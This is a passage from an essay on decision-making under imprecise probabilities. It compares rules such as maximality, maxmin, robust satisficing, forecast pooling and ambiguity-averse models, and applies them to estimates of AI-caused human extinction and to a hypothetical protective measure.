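A commenter on the essay defends maximality as correct. The commenter argues that each prior in the set is an acceptable way of representing the evidence and none is a meaningful outlier, so if two of them disagree about which option is better, the evidence doesn't settle the question. The essay's author replies that people have no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible probabilities, so the most extreme priors are in the set only because of where someone happened to draw the line.

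The commenter's position makes sense for a set that one person built from their own evidence. It fits a collection of experts' answers less well, because the decision-maker also knows how many people gave answers near each value and something about who they were. Using that information may be wise, but it means treating some answers as more credible than others, and the decision-maker then gives up the assumption that led them to admit every answer.

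The essay suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. One simple version compares the midpoints of the options' expected values. For the protective measure, this amounts to using an extinction probability of about 50%, the same as under the rule that weights the best and worst cases equally.

Comparing midpoints can also reverse a ranking when the same background event is added to both options. In the author's example, option A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four priors, and option B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 and −1, so A is better. Adding a background event with expected values of −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options changes the midpoints to −1 and 0, so B is now better, even though the difference between A and B is unchanged under every prior. The author thinks this may be acceptable and doesn't firmly endorse the midpoint version. The reversal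 would be awkward for a government, because its choice between two safeguards could depend on a risk that neither affects.

Robert Lempert and other policy analysts at RAND, a research organisation, developed other methods for decisions where nobody can agree on probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines robust satisficing, the principle behind these methods. Roughly, it recommends an option that does well enough across a wide range of possibilities, even if another would do better in some of them.

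Suppose an option does "well enough" if it comes within 50 lives of the better option. Buying the measure then passes at any extinction probability above 0.625%, and refusing passes at any probability below 1.875%. Which option is more robust depends on the scale. On the ordinary probability scale, buying passes across more than 99% of the working interval and refusing across less than 2%. In log-odds, buying passes across about 5 of the 14 units and refusing across about 9. If the allowed shortfall is 100 lives instead, buying passes everywhere, because it never does more than 100 lives worse than refusing.

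Choosing a scale comes close to choosing a probability distribution over the interval. This supports a general concern in *Tough enough?* that robust satisficing may seem plausible only because people are implicitly using the probabilities they were supposed to lack. The paper also considers why anyone should settle for a good enough option when they could look for the best one and count robustness as one of its merits.

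### Elga's two bets

Permissive rules face a different problem when decisions come one after another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on a claim H that together guarantee a gain of $5. Bet A pays if H is false, and Bet B pays if H is true. Someone with a single credence in H should accept A if that credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, and so should always accept at least one. If a person's credence runs from 10% to 80%, E-admissibility and maximality treat each bet as optional when it arrives, so the person can refuse both and miss out on the guaranteed $5.

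Elga argues that no perfectly rational person who knew both bets were coming would do this. A July 2026 forum post, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, shares the paper and uses its argument to dismiss DiGiovanni's conclusion altogether. If rational credences are always single numbers, a rational person doesn't have a set of priors that give different answers about which charity is better.

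The protective measure can produce a loss in much the same way. A government may buy it for $1 billion. If a contractor later offers to cancel it and return $900 million, the break-even probability for keeping it is 1.125%, so the government may accept. It would then be $100 million poorer and without the measure, which is worse under every prior in the set than never buying it.

Schervish and colleagues prove that none of the three rules can produce a sure loss from a finite combination of bets if the rule requires the person to accept each bet over making no bet. This result doesn't cover the government's case, because the rules permitted each step without requiring it. People can still reach a sure loss through choices that the rules leave optional.

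The simplest reply is to apply the rule to whole plans. Accepting both of Elga's bets is worth $5 more than refusing both, whatever the probability of H, so E-admissibility and maximality both forbid the plan of refusing both. They also forbid the plan of buying the measure and then cancelling it.

A plan helps only if the person sticks to it. Someone who has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B is in the same financial position as someone who was only offered Bet B. It seems strange that the first person must accept Bet B when the second may refuse it. A defender of this requirement has to say that past choices can matter even when they no longer affect the payoffs. That is easier to believe of a government, which has records, budgets and commitments, than of a bettor who cares only about money.

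Levi accepts this result. According to Elga, Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions, and thought that requiring it would make people's judgements too rigid over time. But E-admissibility is only the first step in Levi's theory. The person then chooses among the permitted options using secondary criteria, one of which Levi calls security. If security means having the highest minimum expected value, it solves the problem for a person who looks ahead. If they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, since that guarantees $5, but if they refuse A, they will refuse B to avoid a possible loss. Because they can foresee this, they accept A and then B.

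Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maxmin used alone gives the same answer. Maxmin can make people pay to avoid information, a finding Elga traces to a 2004 paper in which Teddy Seidenfeld compared maxmin with E-admissibility.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness. Under one common theory of vagueness, for example, a vague statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Every precise credence requires accepting at least one of the bets, so refusing both is definitely irrational. Which bet to accept remains indefinite, because different precise credences give different answers.

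This keeps the imprecision and correctly counts refusing both bets as wrong, but the person still doesn't know what to do when offered Bet A. Refusing it isn't definitely wrong, and refusing Bet B afterwards isn't definitely wrong either. Elga's example is therefore a good reason not to apply permissive rules to one decision at a time. It is a weaker reason to insist on a single credence, because planning ahead also avoids the sure loss.

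### Whether permission is guidance

The practical complaint about both rules is that they permit almost anything. Two governments could follow opposite policies for decades without breaking either rule.

The two rules do forbid some choices. If two measures each remove one millionth of the risk, but one sacrifices 100 lives and the other 90, the second is better under every prior, so a government may not choose the first. If both sacrifice the same number of lives, it must choose the one that removes more of the risk, as long as no prior in the set puts the risk at zero and everyone agrees about how well each measure works. The rules can therefore guide a foundation that has already decided to spend money on AI safety, even though they don't settle whether it should.

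Levi's secondary criteria narrow the choice further, but they make the recommendation depend on extreme estimates again. One of them, security, selects the permitted option with the best worst case. For the protective measure, it gives the same answers as maxmin. In the three-option problem, E-admissibility removes the hedge, and security then recommends building, which is worth at least 0.001, over stopping, which is worth at least 10^-11. If the most pessimistic expert rounded their estimate up to exactly 1, building could be worth nothing, and security would recommend stopping.

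Defenders of maximality can say that permitting both options is right when the evidence supports nothing stronger. Mogensen quotes Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who say the rule "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". The rule also does not treat the options as equally good. If buying and refusing were equal in value, a discount of one dollar would make buying better. Here a discount of $900 million would still leave both permitted, because the value of buying relative to refusing varies across the priors by far more than that.

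This defence is convincing as a description of what the whole range of estimates supports. A government still has to decide whether to buy the measure, and it can do so on grounds that don't depend on the probability of extinction, such as what voters want or whether it can reverse the decision later. If it wants to decide based on that probability when the price is $1 billion, it has to exclude some published estimates or weight some more heavily than others.

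## Ways to narrow the range

A decision-maker who wants the probability of extinction to settle the choice can wait for evidence to narrow the interval, or can narrow it by judgement. Evidence narrows an interval less than one might expect.

### What evidence does to the interval

Evidence that everyone in the set reads the same way multiplies all their odds by the same factor. Suppose researchers made a discovery reassuring enough to bring someone down from 0.999 to 1%. Odds of 999 to 1 would have to become 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio would be

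(1/99) ÷ 999 = 1/98,901

or about 1 to 100,000. The same discovery would lower 10^-11 to about 10^-16. The odds at the two ends would still differ by fourteen factors of ten.

The discovery would still settle the running example, because everyone in the set would then be below the break-even probability of 1.25% and would agree that the measure is not worth 100 lives, or $1 billion. Evidence of 79,000 to 1 against extinction would be enough for that. Getting everyone to agree to buy the measure would take much stronger evidence, about 1.3 billion to 1 in favour of extinction, because the lower end of the working interval is much further from 1.25% in log-odds. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project expected to move from 0.1% to 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. That implies a ratio of about 10, so it would take more than nine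 independent findings of that strength to reach 1.3 billion to 1.

All this assumes that people interpret the evidence the same way. Suppose an AI system caused a disaster that killed thousands. The person at 0.999 might think such a disaster is ten times as likely in a world where AI goes on to cause extinction as in one where it doesn't. The person at 10^-11 might think it is one-tenth as likely, because an early disaster would lead people to take precautions. The disaster would then widen the gap between their log-odds from 14 to 16.

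Evidence can even make a precise credence imprecise, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Roger White that works with any claim whose truth is unknown, such as the claim that AI will cause human extinction. Someone who knows the answer writes "it will" on one side of a fair coin and "it won't" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. They hide which side is heads and toss the coin. Before looking, everyone gives heads a probability of one half. If "it will" lands face up, the coin has landed heads if and only if AI will cause extinction, so a person with the working interval now has a credence in heads that runs from 10^-11 to 0.999. Seeing "it won't" would widen their credence just as much.

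### Belief inertia

A set that runs all the way from 0 to 1 never moves. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, uses an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth are. If p is someone's credence that all are green, then drawing one green marble raises it to

p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

This gives 0 when p is 0, 1 when p is 1, and every value in between for some p in between. The interval therefore stays the same, even after four billion green marbles in a row. Leaving out the end points doesn't help, because the set still contains priors as close to 0 as anyone likes. Rinard thinks a person who has seen four billion green marbles should at least be more confident than not that all are green, and concludes that the vacuous interval is never the right response to a lack of evidence.

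The working interval would do much better with this urn, because each green marble multiplies the odds by ten, so thirteen of them would raise the lower end from 10^-11 to about 99%. Inertia is a problem for the variant that starts at exactly 0, and for anyone who includes every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out.

Joyce, like Walley, accepts inertia under complete ignorance. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* quotes Joyce's defence that "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about what the data would show. Someone who has never thought about how a coin's past tosses bear on the next one has no reason to change their mind when they see the tosses.

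Vallinder replies that, on Joyce's own principles, the problem would affect almost every belief. If a rational person must include every credence that the evidence permits, then before they have any evidence, their credence in any factual claim runs from 0 to 1. Knowing an objective chance would narrow that range, but people seldom know one, and their inert beliefs would prevent them from using evidence to establish it. The range would stay at 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically proved the claim true or false. Vallinder finds this absurd and gives the example of a friend who loves spicy food and may order a very hot curry tonight. The credence that the friend will order it should clearly be above 0.001 and below 0.9, even though nobody has calculated a chance.

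The obvious repair is to throw out extreme priors, and Joyce suggested a version of it without endorsing it. Vallinder proves that it fails. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, explains why, with a formula for a person's credence that a coin of unknown bias will land heads next:

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

Here γ is the credence they started with, h is the number of heads seen in n tosses, and λ measures how stubborn they are. For example, three people might all start at 0.9 and then see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

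| Stubbornness (λ) | Credence in heads after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5004 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8996 |

None of these credences was extreme at the start, but the last has hardly changed. A set with no limit on λ always contains a member whose λ is high enough to keep its credence almost unchanged. Bradley's solution is to limit λ but not γ. If λ can't exceed 2, the interval starts at 0 to 1 and shrinks to 0.499 to 0.501 after the same tosses. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, also wants to exclude inert states of belief, but by a condition on the set as a whole, whereas Bradley's limit applies to each member.

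This answer is convincing for coins, but for extinction it can only lower the upper end of the range. The lower end of Bradley's interval is h/(n + λ), where h is the number of extinctions anyone has observed, which is always 0. More years of survival would lower the upper end, but only an extinction could raise the lower end above 0. The formula also leaves out the indirect evidence that people who think AI is dangerous rely on, such as how AI systems behave in tests.

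Other replies change how the set of priors is updated. One proposal is to discard any prior that gave too low a probability to what then happened. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, and that the set may end up empty. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament show how easily something like this could happen. Suppose the superforecasters and the experts are the two members of a set, and any member that gave an outcome less than 5% is discarded. If the three language-model tests and the Mathematical Olympiad are considered one at a time, the experts stay in the set, and the superforecasters are discarded only at the Olympiad, to which they gave 2.3%. If the four outcomes are instead considered together and treated as independent, the experts' probability for all four is only 0.2%, and both members are discarded, leaving the set empty.

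Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes that people keep the conditional beliefs they are most confident in and give up those they are less confident in. This rule avoids the problem with complete ignorance. *Evidentialism, inertia, and imprecise probability* defends an older system by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which updating by Bayes' rule is only a special case and which avoids inertia in a wide range of circumstances. Each of these proposals lets people learn more by adding a limit, a threshold or a ranking to the set of priors, and someone has to choose that addition.

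### Leaving people out

A decision-maker who can't wait for a billion-to-one discovery has to narrow the range by judgement. The table shows how the main methods affect the decision about the $1 billion measure.

| Method | Result | Buy? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop exact zeros | 10^-11 to 0.999 | Unsettled | The zeros stand for small positive numbers |
| Keep the tournament's 5th to 95th percentile | One in a million to 37% | Unsettled | The most extreme answers are the least reliable |
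| Keep the medians of superforecasters and AI experts | 0.38% to 3% | Unsettled | Disagreement within each group is only noise |
| Take the tournament's mean | 8.9% | Yes | One participant is right, and each is equally likely to be that one |
| Take its median | 1% | No | Only the order of the answers matters |
| Average its log-odds | 0.43% | No | Participants read the same evidence, and their errors cancel in log-odds |

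Dropping the zeros is the easiest choice to defend, since no evidence can change a credence of exactly 0. It doesn't change this decision, and would do so only if so many future lives were at stake that even a probability of 10^-11 justified the cost.

Trimming drops the highest and lowest estimates, as diving competitions do with judges' marks. It protects against typing errors, jokes and people who exaggerate for effect. But it may also discard the estimate of someone who has understood something the others haven't, and being far from the middle isn't evidence of a mistake.

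Trimming the extreme answers also can't settle this decision until almost nobody is left. Cutting the same number of people from each end always keeps the median, which is 1% in the tournament when answers of zero are excluded, close to the break-even probability of 1.25%. If the answers followed a bell curve in log-odds as broad as the tournament's, the decision-maker would have to discard about 48% of them from each end before the remaining participants agreed on whether to buy. Cutting from only one end would settle the question sooner, but to reach agreement on buying, the decision-maker would have to discard more than half the participants for being too optimistic.

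The group medians span a much narrower interval, but it still contains 1.25%. Using this interval also counts the differences between professions but ignores the larger differences within them, for no obvious reason.

Comparing extinction with more familiar risks is a less arbitrary way to set the ends of the range. In another of Rinard's examples, one urn holds a million marbles, all but one of them green, and nobody knows anything about the colours in a second urn. A sensible person is more confident of drawing green from the first urn, so their credence in drawing green from the second must be below 0.999999. Similarly, someone who is definitely more confident that AI will cause human extinction than that a fair coin will land heads 36 times in a row can exclude the forecaster at 10^-11, since the chance of 36 heads is about 1.5 × 10^-11. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than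 six heads in a row, a chance of 1.6%, should buy the measure.

Most people can probably make the first comparison. The superforecasters and the AI experts disagree about the second, and putting it in terms of coins doesn't make it easier to resolve. Rinard also doubts that any interval has exact ends, because there is no lowest number at which a credence stops being definitely wrong. On her reading, an interval such as 0.00001 to 0.99999 should rule out the numbers outside it without implying anything about those inside.

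### Averaging the answers

Averaging the estimates gives a single number, which is always enough to settle the decision, but different averages lead to different decisions. Grilo excluded the zeros and calculated three averages of the tournament's annual risks. Converted into risks up to 2100, the mean is 8.9%, which makes the measure worth about $7 billion. The median is 1%, which makes it worth about $800 million, and the geometric mean is 0.43%, which makes it worth about $340 million. The highest risk is about 21 times the lowest. For risks this small, taking the geometric mean is almost the same as averaging log-odds.

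Averaging annual risks and then converting the average overstates the mean somewhat. The mean of the participants' own answers for 2100 must be between about 3.5% and 8.9%, still well above the break-even probability.

A few very high answers can largely determine the mean. With 156 positive answers, the participant who said 92% adds 0.59 percentage points to the mean of the answers alone. Three answers of 92% would raise the mean enough to justify the measure, even if the other 153 participants had all said zero.

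The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because very low estimates can pull it down sharply. A single exact zero makes it zero, as seven people's answers would have done if Grilo had not left them out. If those people meant 10^-11, including them lowers the geometric mean from 0.43% to about 0.18%, and if they meant 10^-20, it falls to about 0.07%. Including them as exact zeros lowers the arithmetic mean only from 8.9% to 8.6%.

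The right way to combine experts' estimates depends on why they differ. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each way of combining two probabilities is correct. The ordinary average is correct if the two numbers belong to rival accounts of the situation, only one of which applies. Averaging log-odds is correct if, for example, both sources are repeating the same evidence. Multiplying the odds is correct if the sources have independent evidence and started from the same prior of one half.

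For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, these methods give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, so the choice of method hardly matters. But for the two ends of the working interval, they give about one half, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million.

Multiplying the experts' odds is hard to justify for AI, because the experts have mostly read the same arguments. The ordinary average is easier to justify. The 2023 project traced much of the disagreement to two general outlooks, one that expects the world to change slowly and one that doesn't, and perhaps only one of them is right about AI. The average should then weight each outlook by its plausibility, but the tournament's mean weights them by how many people of each kind the organisers happened to recruit.

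Forecasting researchers often then multiply the average log-odds by a number above 1. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Doubling the average log-odds would turn 0.43% into about 0.002%, cutting the estimate by a factor of more than 200. The method has worked on questions with known answers, but there is no evidence that it works on this one.

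Averaging can also lead to a decision that everyone opposes if people disagree about values as well as probabilities. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 1% and counts 8 billion lives, while another puts it at 0.0008% and counts 10 trillion, including future people. Both expect a proposed measure to save 80 lives but lose 100, so both advise against it. A government that averaged their probabilities and then averaged their values would expect the measure to save about 25,000 lives, and would adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general proof that when people differ on both, no compromise between their probabilities and values can be relied on to respect the preferences they share.

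### Weighting by track record

A better forecaster should count for more. Suppose the experts' median of 3% gets weight w and the superforecasters' 0.38% gets the rest. Then the weighted average is

3% × w + 0.38% × (1 − w)

which passes 1.25% when w is about one third. If the decision-maker averages log-odds instead, the experts need about 57% of the weight.

The tournament offers several track records. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so each should get half the weight. An ordinary average then gives a risk of 1.7%, which is high enough to justify buying the measure, but averaging in log-odds gives 1.1%, which is not. On the four questions about AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes about three times the probability that the superforecasters did, if the four outcomes are treated as one surprise. Starting from equal weights, Bayes'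 rule would then give the experts 75% of the weight and raise the ordinary average to 2.3%. A decision-maker who instead trusted the participants who best predicted one another's answers would use medians of 0.088% and 0.24%, which are too low to justify the measure under any weighting.

There is a case for using each record, though individual accuracy on short-run questions had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-run risk. The AI questions are closest in subject, but they test whether someone can foresee what AI will be able to do, and many people who expect very capable AI still think extinction unlikely. Weighting forecasters by their records is worth doing when those records cover similar questions. For extinction, the decision-maker first has to judge which questions are similar, and the weights depend mostly on that judgement.

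### Wider sets for higher stakes

Some decision theorists prefer to keep all the probabilities but give the extreme ones less influence. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) starts from the idea that the more there is to lose, the more confident a person should be in a probability before relying on it. In Hill's example, a regional governor accepts experts' estimate that fumes from a planned factory have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching nearby farms. The experts later give the same figure for pollen from genetically modified maize proposed for the same site, but the possible gains and losses are a thousand times larger, so the governor no longer wants to rely on the estimate.

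Ordinary maxmin can't explain this. Multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand never changes which option it recommends, because it uses the same set of priors each time. Hill replaces the single set with a nested series, from small sets to large ones. A small set supports many precise judgements, but the person holds them with little confidence. A large set supports only a few, held with great confidence. A function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, D, picks a set for each level of stakes, and the value of an option f becomes

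V(f) = min over P in D(stakes of f) of E_P[u(f)]

Hill illustrates the rule with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. Its expected value is $9,989.90 if ten balls are red, so the governor takes it. When the sums are a thousand times larger, the governor relies only on the known limit of 10,000 red balls. The bet's expected value could then be as low as minus $100,000, so the governor declines.

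To apply this to AI, a decision-maker could nest the intervals from the table of methods around the tournament's median of 1%, though someone else might reasonably order them differently. The table shows what maxmin recommends with each set, if everyone agrees about how well the measure and the pause work. As before, the pause removes a tenth of the risk and loses the equivalent of 40 million lives.

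| Set of priors | Highest price for the measure | Lives the pause saves in the worst case | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% alone | $800 million | 8 million | No |
| 0.38% to 3% | $2.4 billion | 24 million | No |
| One in a million to 37% | $30 billion | 296 million | Yes |
| 10^-11 to 0.999 | $80 billion | 799 million | Yes |

Hill measures an option's stakes by its worst possible outcome. That outcome is human extinction for both the measure and doing nothing, so the stakes are at their maximum and the rule uses the widest set. It then gives the same result as maxmin on the full working interval and recommends buying the measure at any price up to about $80 billion. (This application, like the one below for the smooth model, is a derivation and not a published result.) The rule reduces the influence of extreme experts in decisions about factories and vaccines, but not in decisions about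 extinction.

Hill chose that measure of stakes only as an example. A decision-maker could instead ask how many lives the choice itself could save or lose. The protective measure saves at most about 8,000 lives, which might justify using the interval from 0.38% to 3%. They would then pay at most $2.4 billion, so they would still buy it at $1 billion. The pause could save hundreds of millions of lives, so they would use the widest set, and maxmin would recommend pausing.

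An opponent of the pause could fairly object that so drastic a step should require more confidence, but under this rule its size becomes a reason to take it. This happens because maxmin judges continuing AI development by the most pessimistic probability in the set, which can become more pessimistic as the set widens. Hill's approach also works with other rules, such as E-admissibility and maximality, under which the widest set would permit both pausing and continuing.

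Judging the stakes by the price of the measure would have a stranger result. Suppose a government uses the set from 0.38% to 3% for purchases below $5 billion and the set up to 37% for larger ones. It would refuse the measure at $3 billion, because that is above the $2.4 billion limit under the narrower set, but would buy it at $6 billion.

According to Vallinder, the philosopher Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who wrote about stubborn priors) makes a related proposal, that people rank their probability judgements by confidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, someone's interval for the next toss might still run from 0 to 1, but they could be more confident that the probability is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6. This would let a person learn even when the ends of the interval don't move. For AI extinction, the difficulty is finding evidence to justify such a ranking.

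### Weights over the experts

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let every prior influence the decision. The decision-maker assigns a weight μ to each prior, as a probability that it is the right one, and values an option by

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

The model applies the function φ to each expected utility before averaging them. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If φ curves so that bad results count for more, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity, and as the curve gets sharper, the choice approaches maxmin. Klibanoff and colleagues consider it a key feature that the model separates what the decision-maker believes (μ) from how they feel about not knowing (φ).

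Suppose a government gives 99% of the weight to the expert at 10^-11 and 1% to the expert at 0.999, so the average is about 1%. Let φ be such that, when the government weighs a small change in the risk, it counts a life lost under the pessimist's prior k times as heavily as a life lost under the optimist's. The government then acts on a probability of approximately

0.01k / (0.99 + 0.01k)

| Extra weight on the worse prior (k) | Probability acted on | Highest price for the measure |
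|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $800 million |
| 3 | 2.9% | $2.4 billion |
| 100 | 50% | $40 billion |
| 10,000 | 99% | $79 billion |

If the measure costs $1 billion, a government that is neutral towards ambiguity refuses it, while one with even a mild aversion to ambiguity buys it. Caution increases gradually with k, the degree of ambiguity aversion, and an expert with a tiny weight has little influence unless k is very large. This answers the complaint that one person's estimate determines the decision under maxmin.

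The model also produces a milder form of the reversal that happens when a pessimist thinks the measure is useless. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an expert who puts the risk at 3% and thinks the measure removes a millionth of the risk, and 1% goes to someone who puts it at 99.9% and thinks the measure does nothing. As k rises from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000, the highest price falls from $2.4 billion to $1.2 billion and then to about $24 million. It falls because someone more averse to ambiguity gives more weight to the case in which the money is wasted.

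The drawback of this flexibility is that the decision-maker has to supply the weights. If they could defend giving the pessimist 1% and not 2%, they would already have a single probability, and many people use sets because they can't defend one. Hill makes much the same complaint, and points out that a nested series requires only an order of confidence, whereas the smooth model requires exact weights and an exact curve. But somebody using a nested series must still decide which level of stakes goes with which set.

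### Whether to narrow it at all

Some philosophers would leave the interval as it is. If the evidence doesn't favour one probability over another, a wide interval reflects that accurately, and narrowing it suggests knowledge that nobody has. Having to name a number doesn't give someone a reason to choose 0.8. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accuses orthodox Bayesians of "advocating false precision".

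This is a strong argument against replacing the tournament's answers with a single number, 0.43% or 8.9%, and forgetting where it came from. It is a weaker defence of the working interval. The interval's ends come from one forecaster and one computer scientist who answered different questions, and its width depends partly on how many people researchers and journalists asked, so an honest report of ignorance about AI could easily be narrower or wider.

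Elga's argument that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down a sure gain supports using a single credence, which also avoids belief inertia. In the coin example, anyone with a fixed λ eventually gets close to the truth, however stubborn they are. People with single credences can also represent weak evidence by how easily their credences would change. Two people may both put the risk of extinction at 1%, but if one would jump to 20% after a single alarming test result and the other would hardly move, the first has the less settled opinion. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls the stability of a credence its resilience. Resilience affects how much each person should pay for further research, but if they have to decide about the measure today, both should refuse it.

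Vallinder's conclusion leaves both sides with the same problem. To escape inertia, defenders of sets have to let people go somewhat beyond the evidence, and how far to go is partly a matter of taste. Defenders of single credences have always faced the same objection, because they need a prior and can't agree on one. If one official at a ministry has a credence of 1% and another has 2%, each knows what to recommend about the measure, but their minister still has to choose between the two numbers without evidence that favors either.
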